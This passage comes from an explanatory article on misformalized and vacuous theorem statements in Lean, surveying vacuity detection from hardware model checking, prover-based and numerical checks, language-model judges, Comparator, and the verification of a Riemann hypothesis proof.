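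A direct test would be to train two copies of a prover, one on a set that includes vacuous theorems and one on the same set without them, and compare how often each tries to prove `False` when given new theorems. Even a clear difference might matter little in practice, because when the hypotheses are consistent, the search for a contradiction fails and only uses some computing time.

### Failures or useful audits?

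A proof that exploits a faulty statement raises a prover's score without showing the ability being tested. It can also lead to an announcement that experts then have to correct. Feng and colleagues complain that misleading claims about Erdős problems have spread on social media, and add that formal verification does not help to decide whether a solution addresses the intended problem. When the news about Problem 124 broke, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the Lean statement, "before everyone goes crazy".

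Such proofs are useful to people who maintain collections of formal statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues call their agents powerful tools for detecting misformalizations, and the *Formal Conjectures* team treats proofs and disproofs by AI systems as a way of auditing its collection. A proof is also more informative than a warning that something may be wrong. In the FormalMATH proof, the line that applies `ha` to 0 shows that the hypothesis is impossible and which case to exclude.

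These views are compatible, because a proof of a misformalized statement can be a valuable bug report even if it is worthless as evidence of the prover's ability. For the bug report to be useful, someone has to read it and correct the statement. In the 2025 discussion, Joseph Myers suggested running an AI system on everything in *Formal Conjectures* as of a given date and publishing all the successes, the failures and the misformalized statements it exposed. That would separate the bug reports from the evidence of ability.

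This kind of audit would still miss errors that leave a problem as hard as the intended one, and AlphaProof Nexus left 344 of the 353 Erdős statements unresolved.

An unintended proof can also be a step towards the intended result. Problem 57 on Ben Green's list asks whether two spaces of functions on an abelian group are the same. AlphaProof Nexus first solved it for real-valued functions, and Green then told the team he had meant complex-valued ones. The system could not immediately solve that version, but numerical calculations suggested a counterexample on the cyclic group with three elements. The team wrote a Lean statement that this counterexample refutes the intended conjecture, and the system proved that statement.

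## Can a machine detect that a statement is vacuous?

A vacuity check deliberately searches for contradictory hypotheses, which a prover may also run into by accident. Such checks can often determine whether a theorem is vacuous, but no program can do so in every case. Vacuity checking comes from hardware verification, where engineers in the 1990s noticed that some of their specifications passed for the wrong reason.

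### "Every request is acknowledged"

Chip designers use model checkers, which are programs that test whether a design meets a specification in every possible run. If the specification fails, the model checker prints a run that violates it. If it passes, most of the early tools gave no further explanation. Consider this specification:

at every moment, if there is a request, an acknowledgement follows at that moment or later.

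A rule that begins "if a request is sent" passes in a system that never sends one, because the "if" part is always false. Engineers call this antecedent failure, after the logician's word for the "if" part. At first they wrote extra checks by hand to confirm that the "if" part is sometimes true.

In 1997 Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa published an automatic method for detecting vacuous passes. Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003), in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, quote the IBM group as finding that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. The IBM group's definition covers more than antecedent failure. A specification passes vacuously if some part of it could be replaced with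 any other formula and the specification would still pass.

Nobody can try every replacement, because there are infinitely many. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1999) uses polarity to reduce the work to one replacement for each part. It replaces a part with "false" if its polarity is positive and with "true" if its polarity is negative. Each replacement makes the specification as strong as possible, so if the specification still passes, it would pass with any other replacement.

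In the example, "acknowledgement" is positive. Replacing it with "false" gives "if there is a request, something impossible follows", which means that there is never a request. "Request" is negative, and replacing it with "true" gives "at every moment, an acknowledgement follows at that moment or later", which means that the acknowledgements never stop. Here are the results for three systems:

| System | Original specification | "There is never a request" | "Acknowledgements never stop" |
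|---|---|---|---|
| Sends neither requests nor acknowledgements | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Sends requests, and acknowledges at every moment regardless | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Sends occasional requests, and acknowledges only those | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Only the last system passes for the intended reason. The first passes because no request ever occurs, which is called antecedent failure. In the second, requests occur, but the specification would hold without them.

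The rule fails for a part that occurs with both polarities, such as "the light is on" in the specification "if the light is on now, it is on at the next moment". Replacing both occurrences with "true" gives a specification that always passes, and so does replacing both with "false". But the light does matter, because the original specification fails if the light is on now and off at the next moment. Armoni and colleagues therefore replace such a part with an arbitrary signal, which may be on or off at each moment, and check whether the specification holds for every such signal.

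They used their method on processor designs at Intel. It was most useful when engineers had removed something important while simplifying a design or adding assumptions to make model checking feasible. In one case, a wrong assumption about the environment had fixed a signal at "false". The running time of the vacuity checks varied widely. For one property, the original check took 1,936 seconds and the vacuity checks took 2,051. For another, the original check took 611 seconds and the vacuity checks took 16,132.

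Not every vacuous pass is worth reporting. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and could be made stronger without failing. Some of these are harmless, like a theorem with a redundant hypothesis. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) note that engineers do not regard every detected vacuity as a problem. They recommend looking only for an extended form of antecedent failure, which in their experience always indicated a real fault.

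### The same rule for theorems

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* points out that it is unclear how to define vacuity for a formula when there is no system meant to satisfy it. A theorem has no such system, because it must hold for all values of its variables. But Kupferman and Vardi's rule still makes sense if "passes" means "has a proof".

A theorem's goal is positive, so the rule replaces it with `False`. A proof of the resulting statement, "if H₁ and … and Hₖ, then `False`", shows that the theorem is vacuous. A hypothesis is negative, so the rule replaces it with `True`, which amounts to deleting it. If the theorem can still be proved, the hypothesis was unnecessary.

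An unnecessary hypothesis is often deliberate. Mei and Douglas print a Lean version of the reflection formula for the gamma function,

Γ(s)·Γ(1 − s) = π / sin(πs),

with the hypothesis that s is not an integer. The formula holds in Lean even without this hypothesis. If s is an integer, then s or 1 − s is 0 or negative, where Mathlib gives Γ the default value 0, so the left side is 0. The right side is π/0, which is also 0. Mei and Douglas kept the condition to match their source. A contradictory set of hypotheses is a far better sign of an error, so the checks below concentrate on that.

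### Proving `False` from the hypotheses

The most direct check is to keep the hypotheses, replace the goal with `False` and run a prover. If the prover succeeds, the theorem is vacuous. If it fails, the hypotheses may still be contradictory, because the prover may have been too weak to prove it.

The vacuity checker that Ammanamanchi and colleagues built works this way, using the tactics `omega` and `simp`. It handles cases like an integer that is both negative and positive. A companion checker looks for variables that range over an empty type, such as `Fin 0` (the natural numbers below 0), because any claim about every element of an empty type is true.

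A language model can go further because it can choose which values to try. In 2024 DeepSeek's researchers cleaned the training data for their first DeepSeek-Prover model by having the model try to prove `False` from the hypotheses of machine-translated statements. They discarded a statement if the attempt succeeded, and they called this method hypothesis rejection. One of their examples assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, which fails at z = 0. `omega` does not reason about complex numbers, but a model only has to write one line that applies the hypothesis to 0.

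A proof of `False` from a theorem's hypotheses does not show whether the author intended the contradiction. For a non-existence theorem such as Fermat's, someone has to move the condition it rules out from the hypotheses into the goal before checking whether the hypotheses are contradictory.

### Keeping the proof and changing the goal

Another check starts from a finished proof. Mei and Douglas replace the goal with an arbitrary proposition called `VacQ`, about which Lean knows nothing, and test whether the old proof still compiles. For the FormalMATH theorem about divisor sums, it does:

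```lean
theorem goal_replaced (VacQ : Prop) (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) : VacQ := by
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

`VacQ` can be any proposition, including `False`, so a proof that compiles after the replacement also proves that the hypotheses are contradictory. `VacQ` resembles the arbitrary signal in hardware verification, but a goal has only one polarity, so replacing it with `False` would be enough.

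This check does not have to search for a contradiction. The one in DLMF 7.13.5, the theorem about zeros of the Fresnel integral, is much too hard for `omega` and `simp` to find. But a prover had already derived it while proving the theorem, so the check only had to recompile that proof with a different goal.

The disadvantage is that the check tests one proof rather than the theorem. Here are two proofs of the vacuous version of Euclid's theorem, which assumes that a natural number N is below 0:

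```lean
theorem euclid_direct (N : ℕ) (h : N < 0) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, N < p ∧ Nat.Prime p :=
  Nat.exists_infinite_primes (N + 1)

theorem euclid_vacuous (N : ℕ) (h : N < 0) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, N < p ∧ Nat.Prime p :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)
```

The theorems `euclid_vacuous` and `euclid_direct` have the same contradictory hypothesis, `h`. The proof of `euclid_vacuous` derives a contradiction from `h`, so it also proves `VacQ`. The proof of `euclid_direct` ignores `h` and cites the library's version of Euclid's theorem. It produces a prime, so Lean rejects it as a proof of `VacQ` and the check reports nothing.

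Even a proof that relies on the contradiction can go undetected. The goal of the theorem about divisor sums begins with "for all n", and many provers would start with `intro n`, which introduces the variable. That line fails when the goal is `VacQ`, which does not begin with "for all", even though the rest of the proof would have derived `False`. A more robust version could keep the opening "for all" and replace only what follows, or give the old proof to a prover as a hint for proving `False`.

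Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has a related option that warns when its automatic solver has proved a claim from contradictory assumptions. The verifier gives the solver each claim about a program, together with the facts known at that point. A programmer who is deliberately arguing by contradiction can mark the claim to silence the warning.

### Finding a witness

To show that a theorem is not vacuous, somebody has to produce an object that satisfies all its hypotheses, or at least prove that one exists. In Lean this is a separate theorem, with the variables after "there exists" and the hypotheses joined by "and". If the author of `toy` had meant to require that n be above 2 and below 5, this line would show that the corrected hypotheses are consistent:

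```lean
example : ∃ n : ℕ, 2 < n ∧ n < 5 := ⟨3, by norm_num⟩
```

The witness theorem contradicts the theorem that the hypotheses imply `False`, so at most one of them can be proved as long as Lean's logic is consistent.

A witness can be too simple to be reassuring. For example, the hypotheses about the cyclic sequence a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ have a witness only when n = 0. Asking for a typical witness, such as a sequence with n = 3, is therefore better than accepting any witness.

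Finding witnesses is easy for many competition problems but hard for much of research mathematics. The hypotheses may describe an object that takes thousands of lines to construct, as with the Wolf spaces in the LeBrun–Salamon project. If a hypothesis is a borrowed theorem, the only way to show it holds is to prove it.

### Trying to refute the statement

A prover can also attack the statement as a whole by proving its negation, which amounts to showing that a counterexample exists.

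Some false statements have small counterexamples that a simple search can find. In one problem from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, t is a whole number from 1 to 6, P = t² − 12t + 180, and the task is to find when P = 160. The answer is t = 2, but the Lean version uses natural numbers, where 4 − 24 is 0, so P is 180. A search through the six possible values of t finds that the intended answer is a counterexample to the theorem.

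When Yu and colleagues built FormalMATH, they used a language-model prover to filter out candidate statements it could disprove. One statement claimed that the numbers above 1 with a certain property are exactly 6, 9 and 15. The prover disproved it by checking a bounded number of cases to show that 7 also has the property. The filter removed 1.6% of the statements.

The filter could not remove any vacuous theorems. A vacuous theorem is true, so its negation is false and has no proof. The theorem about divisor sums could therefore pass the filter. A counterexample satisfies all the hypotheses of a theorem, so it proves that the theorem is both false and not vacuous.

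The result is different if a program negates only the goal and keeps the hypotheses. A vacuous theorem then has a proof in both versions, and together the two proofs expose the contradiction:

```lean
example (H G : Prop) (p : H → G) (q : H → ¬G) : ¬H :=
  fun h => q h (p h)
```

A program that treats a proof of "if H, then not G" as a disproof of the theorem would therefore label vacuous theorems as false. Those theorems should be rejected, but the label misidentifies the problem, so the author might repair the goal instead of the hypotheses.

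Proof assistants other than Lean have had counterexample finders for years. Isabelle has two, Quickcheck and Nitpick, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe. Quickcheck tests a statement on random values. Nitpick translates it into a simpler logic and has a solver search for a finite structure in which the statement is false. Adapting these methods to Lean is harder because its types can depend on values, but the Chako project has connected Lean to the model finder Nunchaku.

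A counterexample finder can also help show that a theorem is not vacuous, by looking for a witness that satisfies its hypotheses. If you change the goal to `False`, every such witness is a counterexample, because `False` never holds.

| Check | What success establishes | What failure establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Prove `False` from the hypotheses | The theorem is vacuous | Nothing |
| Replace the goal in a finished proof | The theorem is vacuous | This proof needs the original goal, or something of its form |
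| Exhibit a witness | The theorem is not vacuous | Nothing |
| Prove the negation of the whole statement | The theorem is false, and so not vacuous | Nothing |

### Why no program can decide every case

Compare two hypotheses about integers x, y and z:

- x³ + y³ + z³ = 41
- x³ + y³ + z³ = 42

No integers satisfy x³ + y³ + z³ = 41. Every integer cube is a multiple of 9, or one more or one less than one, so the sum of three cubes is within 3 of a multiple of 9. But 41 is 5 more than 36 and 4 less than 45. Any theorem about integers that has this equation as a hypothesis is therefore vacuous.

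The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 does have a solution, but nobody knew that until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one after a huge computer search:

(−80538738812075974)³ + 80435758145817515³ + 12602123297335631³ = 42

A checker that tries integers from −10 to 10 finds no solution to either equation, and `omega` finds no contradiction in either because it does not handle cubes of variables. These checks therefore give the same results for both hypotheses, although one is impossible and the other is not. Before 2019, no one knew whether a theorem that assumed the equation with 42 was vacuous.

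More computing power cannot remove this difficulty entirely. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in integers. Any such equation can be the hypothesis of a Lean theorem, and that theorem is vacuous exactly when the equation has no solution. A program that could always recognize vacuous theorems could therefore decide which of these equations have solutions, which is impossible.

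Some equations have no integer solution, but Lean cannot prove that they have none (assuming that Lean's logic is consistent). To see why, suppose one program tries all combinations of integers in turn, while another works through all possible Lean proofs, looking for a proof that the equation has no solution. If one of the two always succeeded, running both side by side would decide whether any given equation has a solution. No algorithm can do that, so both programs must run forever on some equations, and these are the ones with no solution and no Lean proof of that fact. A theorem with such an equation as its hypothesis is vacuous, yet nobody could show this by proving `False` from the hypothesis in Lean.

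Few benchmark problems are likely to involve such equations. Still, only a witness can prove that the hypotheses are consistent. A failed search for a contradiction is evidence, not proof, and its strength depends on the prover and the time it had. A GPT-6 Astra agent spent several hours failing to derive a contradiction from the LeBrun–Salamon assumptions, which was much better evidence than a failed call to `omega`.

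### How well do the checks work?

The vacuity check's best result so far is on DLMF 7.13.5, where it was the only one of several methods compared by Mei and Douglas that caught the wrong translation. They also ran the check on three collections of statements from other projects. Two of them, ProofNet and Zhang and colleagues' Beyond Compilation, come with earlier verdicts on whether each statement is correct. The third, RLM25, contains statements from six research-level Lean projects and has no such verdicts.

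| Collection | Statements | Flagged | Already labelled incorrect | New defects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Compilation | 351 | 23 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| ProofNet | 367 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| RLM25 | 621 | 12 | No labels | 4 | 8 |

More than half of the flags were false alarms in two of the three collections. The vacuity check changes the goal of a proof and tests whether the proof still works, which is conclusive if it does. The check also includes a cruder test, which flags any statement that the tactics `rfl` or `simp` can prove immediately. This test cannot distinguish a theorem that lost its content in translation from a correct theorem that happens to be easy. Beyond Compilation and ProofNet contain no proofs, so only the cruder test could run on them, and their false alarms are not evidence against replacing the goal.

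The check also misses most errors of other kinds. In ProofNet, it flagged only one of 204 statements already labelled incorrect. It is still worth running because it needs no language model and a person can review a dozen flags quickly.

Mei and Douglas planted impossible hypotheses in 20 correct statements, and the vacuity check flagged none of them, probably because the altered statements had no proofs in which to replace the goal. Language models that compared the statements with their sources caught nearly all of them, and some models caught all 20. But the models missed the real contradiction in DLMF 7.13.5, where each hypothesis looks reasonable by itself. Planted errors may therefore be a poor test of how well a method detects errors that arise naturally.

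The checkers for missing guards also raise false alarms, partly because they don't detect guards built into a type, such as a type of positive real numbers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 review the warnings for ProverBench, reducing the number from 427 to 277.

They report that this kept every warning known to be right. But on the 55 warnings they labelled by hand, GPT-5.2 wrongly dismissed seven of the 42 correct ones. Its overall accuracy was about 82%, compared with 76% for keeping every warning. The review saves people time but discards some warnings about real errors.

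### Contradictory specifications for software

Vacuity checks have also returned to the original question from software and hardware, whether anything can satisfy a given specification. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 43 software projects in Lean with 2,705 specifications. An AI agent has to prove that a program meets all the specifications for a project, and in one mode it also has to write the program. The specifications are goals here, so a contradiction between them makes the task impossible instead of too easy. Without a way to report the contradiction, an agent would fail for a reason unrelated to its ability.

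An agent can therefore submit a formal proof that the benchmark is wrong. Vero accepts three kinds:

- a proof that the benchmark's own reference program violates its specifications;
- a proof that no program can satisfy a particular specification;
- a proof that no program can satisfy a group of specifications together, although each can be satisfied separately.

An agent found a conflict between two specifications for Base64, a way of encoding data as text. They concern a function that looks up the meaning of a character. One requires the function to recognize "=", which serves as padding. The other lists ranges of characters that the function must reject, including all those between "9" and "A". The character "=" has code 61, which lies between the codes of "9" (57) and "A" (65). Using natural numbers for the codes, the conflict looks like this in Lean:

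```lean
theorem base64_conflict (f : ℕ → Option (Option ℕ))
    (h₁ : f 61 = some none)
    (h₂ : ∀ c, 57 < c → c < 65 → f c = none) : False := by
  have h := h₂ 61 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
  simp [h₁] at h
```

Here `none` means the function rejects the character, and `some none` means the function accepts it as padding. The proof applies the general rule to 61 and derives two different values for `f 61`. Human reviewers had missed the error. Ye and colleagues corrected it by excluding "=" from the rejected range.

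The audits found 38 faulty specifications in nine of the 43 projects. Only one was a direct conflict of this kind, although the team separately counts six groups of specifications that no program could satisfy together. Of the rest, 18 were mistranslated, 17 were missing conditions, and two did not match the reference program.

Two agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex, carried out the audits. Claude found 33 of the faults and Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If they had searched independently, the estimated total would be about 40 faults (33 × 30 / 25), so only one or two would remain undetected. But the same faults tend to be difficult for different language models to detect, so both agents could easily have missed the same subtle ones.

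The repairs needed checking too. Seven faulty specifications came from a project about bitmasks, which are sequences of on–off values. Three required the combination of two bitmasks to be as long as the first, which fails if the second is shorter. The other four failed for bitmasks so long that the number of "on" values does not fit in a 64-bit machine word. The team's first repair of those four was also wrong, and the second auditor rejected it.

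After the final repair, Ye and colleagues proved in Lean that the reference program satisfies all seven specifications, rather than relying on the agents' failure to find another fault. The program is therefore a witness that the specifications are consistent.

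## How can one tell that a statement means what was intended?

A witness shows that a theorem's hypotheses are consistent, but the theorem may still differ from the intended one. The trivial version of Euclid's theorem, which states only that for every N there is a larger number, has no hypotheses, so checking for contradictory hypotheses cannot reveal the error. Its author meant the larger number to be prime, but nothing in the Lean code shows that. A person or a program has to compare the code with the intended claim, which is in a textbook, a paper or somebody's head.

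Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no program can reliably tell whether a formal statement means what was intended for all mathematical prose. They show that resolving the ambiguities in such prose is in general even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). In practice, people combine several partial tests. Each test measures a property related to faithfulness, such as truth or similarity of wording, and misses errors that don't affect that property.

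### Asking a language model

The simplest test is to ask a language model whether the informal and formal statements match. Zhang and colleagues accept a translation only if it compiles and two AI judges approve it. On 59 translations by the prover Aristotle, the rule's result matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers 54 times.

Its acceptances were more reliable than its rejections. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 translations it accepted. Of the 13 it rejected, six did not compile, and the reviewers found only four of the other seven wrong. In another sample, every reviewer who graded a translation about contractible spaces accepted it, but Gemini, one of the judges, gave it 5 out of 10.

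A second judge adds less than one might expect, because different models make similar mistakes. Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems in the study. Having a model judge each component of a statement separately did not help either. LeanScorer, which works this way, agreed with the reviewers on only 45 of the 59 translations, although it ran on a different model, DeepSeek-V3.

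### Translating back into English

A judge that sees both statements can read the intended meaning into the code. Back-translation is meant to prevent this by hiding the original from the model that interprets the code. In the version that Mei and Douglas use, one model receives the Lean statement and the definitions it depends on, and explains in English what they mean. A second model compares this explanation with the original.

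The team first removes all comments from the Lean code. A comment usually describes what the author intended, so a translator could copy it without reading the code. They use two models because a single model might detect an inconsistency and ignore it. The second model also receives a list of conditions from earlier in the source, since a textbook may state only once per chapter that x is positive.

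Back-translation can fail at either step. The translator may misread the code, as probably happened with the subtraction in the FormalMATH problem about two sets, or the judge may overlook a difference between an accurate translation and the original statement. The theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral passed back-translation even though it orders the zeros wrongly.

### Trying some numbers

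Many formulas can be tested by calculation. Mei and Douglas link each special function in their Lean library to the corresponding function in mpmath, a Python library for high-precision arithmetic. A program picks points from the theorem's domain and computes both sides of the formula at each one. For the reflection formula Γ(s)·Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs), both sides equal π at s = 1/2. If a translator had written π² instead of π in the numerator, the right side would equal π² at that point and the test would fail.

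This test raised few false alarms. It flagged 76 statements in Zhang and colleagues' collection. Of these, 35 were already labeled "incorrect", and experts found a real defect in each of the 41 labeled "correct". In a collection of research-level statements, eight of its 12 flags were right, and the other four were false alarms caused by faulty links between Lean and mpmath.

One of the 41 is a bound for functions f that are holomorphic, meaning differentiable in the complex sense, on a region containing the closed unit disk, with f(0) ≠ 0. The textbook claims that there is a constant C such that, for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1,

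|1 − (a₀ + a₁z + … + aₘzᵐ)| ≤ C·|z|^(m+1),

where aₖ is the k-th derivative of f at 0 divided by k!·f(0). Take f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1. Every derivative of eᶻ at 0 is 1, so the sum is 1 + z and the left side is |z|. The claim becomes |z| ≤ C·|z|², or C ≥ 1/|z| when z is not 0. At z = 0.1 the constant must be at least 10, at z = 0.01 at least 100, and no constant is large enough for every z.

The 1 on the left is probably the mistake. If it were f(z)/f(0), the left side would be the error of a Taylor approximation, and a single C would work for every m. The Lean version copies the textbook accurately, so the language models that called it faithful were right. But none of them reported that the claim is false, and only the numerical check flagged it.

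A numerical check tests whether a statement is true, so it finds a mistranslation only if the mistranslation is false at one of the chosen points. The Lean version of the 1983 olympiad problem that omits the equality cases would pass for every triangle, because the remaining inequality is true. A theorem that covers only half the intended domain would pass too. The check also cannot handle many statements about limits, infinite sums or abstract structures, because they don't have two sides that can be computed and compared.

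### What the combination achieves

Mei and Douglas combined direct judging, back-translation, the numerical check and their vacuity check, and rejected a statement if it failed any of the four. They compared this with using GPT-5.5 as the only judge on three collections. One was FLMF, their own partial formalization of the DLMF, with some deliberately altered statements added.

| Collection | Wrong among accepted, combined | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 alone | Correct but flagged, combined | Correct but flagged, GPT-5.5 alone |
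|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLMF | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 28 of 178 (15.7%) | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation | 3 of 154 (1.9%) | 10 of 227 (4.4%) | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 14 of 153 (9.2%) | 26 of 176 (14.8%) | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combination let through fewer wrong statements in every collection, but it also flagged many more correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the collection. In Beyond Compilation, experts reviewed the flagged statements that had been labelled "correct" and found 61 defects, 43 of them already in the source, and 35 false alarms. In ProofNet, the same review found two defects and 19 false alarms.

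The mechanical checks raised the number of flagged statements from 151 to 195 in the review of Beyond Compilation, but only from 203 to 208 in ProofNet. Most of the gain on ProofNet must therefore have come from having language models review the statements twice. The FLMF result is the least independent of the three because the team developed its checks while building that library.

The percentages would not apply to a collection with fewer errors. More than half of the statements in FLMF and ProofNet are wrong, so a judge that misses one error in ten lets through far more wrong statements there than in a library of the same size where only one statement in 50 is wrong.

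### Proving that two statements are equivalent

If a trusted formal version already exists, a new translation can be tested by proving that each implies the other. This looks like the most rigorous test of all, but it has a logical trap. Any two theorems that have proofs are equivalent:

```lean
example (P Q : Prop) (p : P) (q : Q) : P ↔ Q :=
  ⟨fun _ => q, fun _ => p⟩
```

If Q already has a proof, one can prove that P implies Q by citing that proof, without using P. Any two proved theorems can therefore be proved equivalent, including Fermat's Last Theorem and 2 + 2 = 4. The same is true of a vacuous theorem and any other theorem in the library, so proving a statement equivalent to a known theorem doesn't by itself show that it means what was intended.

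An equivalence proof is therefore informative only if it derives one statement from the other. A method called BEq is designed to ensure this. It checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from, and it searches with fairly weak tools that could seldom prove a hard theorem from scratch. A stronger prover would find more equivalences, but it would also be more likely to prove the second statement independently and cite the first without needing it.

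Weak tools leave many cases undecided. Zhang and colleagues used BEq to compare 40 translations that an expert had confirmed with 183 other accepted translations of the same problems, and it proved 113 pairs equivalent. With trivial differences in notation set aside, all 46 pairs with the same encoding passed, but only 67 of the 137 with different encodings did. The other 70 may still be equivalent.

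This trap does not arise for open conjectures, because neither formal statement has a proof to cite. In 2020 Gomes and Kontorovich stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean using the function 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, and Mathlib later gained a version that uses the zeta function directly. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, write that it would be interesting to prove the two versions equivalent but that they had not attempted it. Such a proof would still be a useful check on both versions, as long as it does not rely on the recent proof of the hypothesis.

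### Test lemmas for new definitions

A short theorem can depend on a long chain of definitions, and an error in any of them changes what it means. One way to test a definition is to prove facts that should follow from it. Here is a plausible attempt to define prime numbers:

```lean
def MyPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

example : ¬ MyPrime 4 := fun h => by
  have := h 2 (by decide)
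  omega

example : MyPrime 1 := fun _ h => Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp h)
```

The definition is correct for every number above 1, including 4, but the last line proves that it counts 1 as prime. An author who tests only 2, 3, 4 and 5 would miss this. Trying to prove that `MyPrime n` and Mathlib's `Nat.Prime n` agree for every n would reveal the error, because the proof fails at 1.

The largest use of test lemmas was in the liquid tensor experiment, a project to formalize a difficult theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. The theorem states that certain groups, written Ext, are all zero. Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* points out that the team could have defined Ext to be zero, which would have made the theorem worthless. A subtler mistake might have had the same effect without anyone noticing.

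The team therefore added a folder of examples that mathematicians with little experience of Lean could read. For the real numbers, the examples prove that Lean's reals are an ordered field in which every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. They also prove that any other field with these properties is isomorphic to Lean's reals in exactly one way, so Lean's definition must be correct.

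Few definitions have such a complete test. More often the examples cover only some typical cases, and the definition could still be wrong elsewhere. Proving that one Ext group is non-zero, for example, would rule out the worst mistake but would not show that all the other Ext groups are right. The test lemmas need checking too, although they are usually much easier to read than the definition.

### Making sure the proof is about the reviewed statement

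Once people trust a statement, they must still check that a submitted proof establishes it and not a lookalike. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can name any complicated statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Lean's notation is flexible enough that a user could redefine the natural numbers and prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

A tool called Comparator guards against this. Someone trusted writes a challenge file with the theorem and a `sorry` in place of the proof. The prover submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. According to The Lean Language Reference, Comparator builds the solution in an isolated environment, exports the proof as plain data, and confirms three things:

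- The two statements match exactly, including every definition they use directly or indirectly.
- Every kernel that the user has selected accepts the proof.
- The proof uses only the permitted axioms.

The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends Comparator for both.

Comparator requires an exact match, which is stricter than equivalence. A prover that establishes a reworded version must also derive the original wording before Comparator will accept the solution. This avoids relying on equivalences that hold for the wrong reason, but the challenge file itself must state the intended theorem. If that file contained the vacuous FormalMATH theorem about divisor sums, Comparator would accept its two-line proof.

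An author can also create the challenge file by copying the theorem out of a finished solution. A contributor to a forum discussion started by Rute recommends this because it gives readers a short version to inspect. But the author may have settled on that statement because it was the one they could prove.

A formal statement published before anyone had a proof can't have been tailored to fit one. Mathlib contains several such statements, and a workshop problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics states the Riemann hypothesis as `theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry`, where `RiemannHypothesis` is Mathlib's definition. Early publication gives experts time to check a statement, but a flaw in an open problem can still go unnoticed until somebody tries to solve it.

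### The Riemann hypothesis in three lines

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, which equals 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is above 1. Only one function agrees with this sum and is holomorphic at every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. With its conditions written as "ifs", Mathlib's version is:

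```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

A reader can check the statement for errors that have spoiled others. The variable n starts at 0, so `-2 * (n + 1)` takes the intended values −2, −4, −6 and so on. Lean converts n to a complex number before multiplying, so negative values are not cut off at 0. The real part `s.re` is a real number, which makes `1 / 2` a half rather than 0. Some numbers also satisfy all the hypotheses, and the best known of them is near 0.5 + 14.13i.

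The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes a point where the zeta function is undefined but Mathlib has to assign it a value. If that value were 0 and the condition were missing, 1 would count as a non-trivial zero with the wrong real part, and the formal Riemann hypothesis would be false. Mathlib's value is about −0.98, so the statement would still mean what was intended without the condition, but including it saves readers from having to check that value.

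The rest depends on `riemannZeta`. Mathlib defines it indirectly, through Fourier analysis, and few readers could check the definition at a glance. But Mathlib also proves that this function agrees with the sum and is holomorphic away from 1, and only ζ has both properties. Loeffler and Stoll list further theorems that serve as tests, including Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6, the product formula over the primes, and the fact that ζ has no zeros with real part 1 or more.

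All this was in place well before Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026. He says he began serious work on the problem that October, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in a joint declaration, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

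According to the full text, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), they relied on Mathlib's statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. They wrote a new file that isolates this statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and the comparison mode of a checker called con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof, which several kernels accepted.

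Nobody had to read the 17 million lines of code to check what the statement means, because the statement depends only on Mathlib. Alpöge himself called the code "full of garbage obviously", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, but untidy code in the proof cannot change the statement's meaning.

HeadTopics reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether the proof yields known equivalents of the Riemann hypothesis. If Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis were too weak, these equivalents should not follow from it.

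Most theorems do not get this much attention. *Did you prove it?* requires a Lean expert to confirm any statement that is not already in Mathlib. The expert has to know both the mathematics and Lean, and may still miss a detail, as the reviewers of CombiBench did.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

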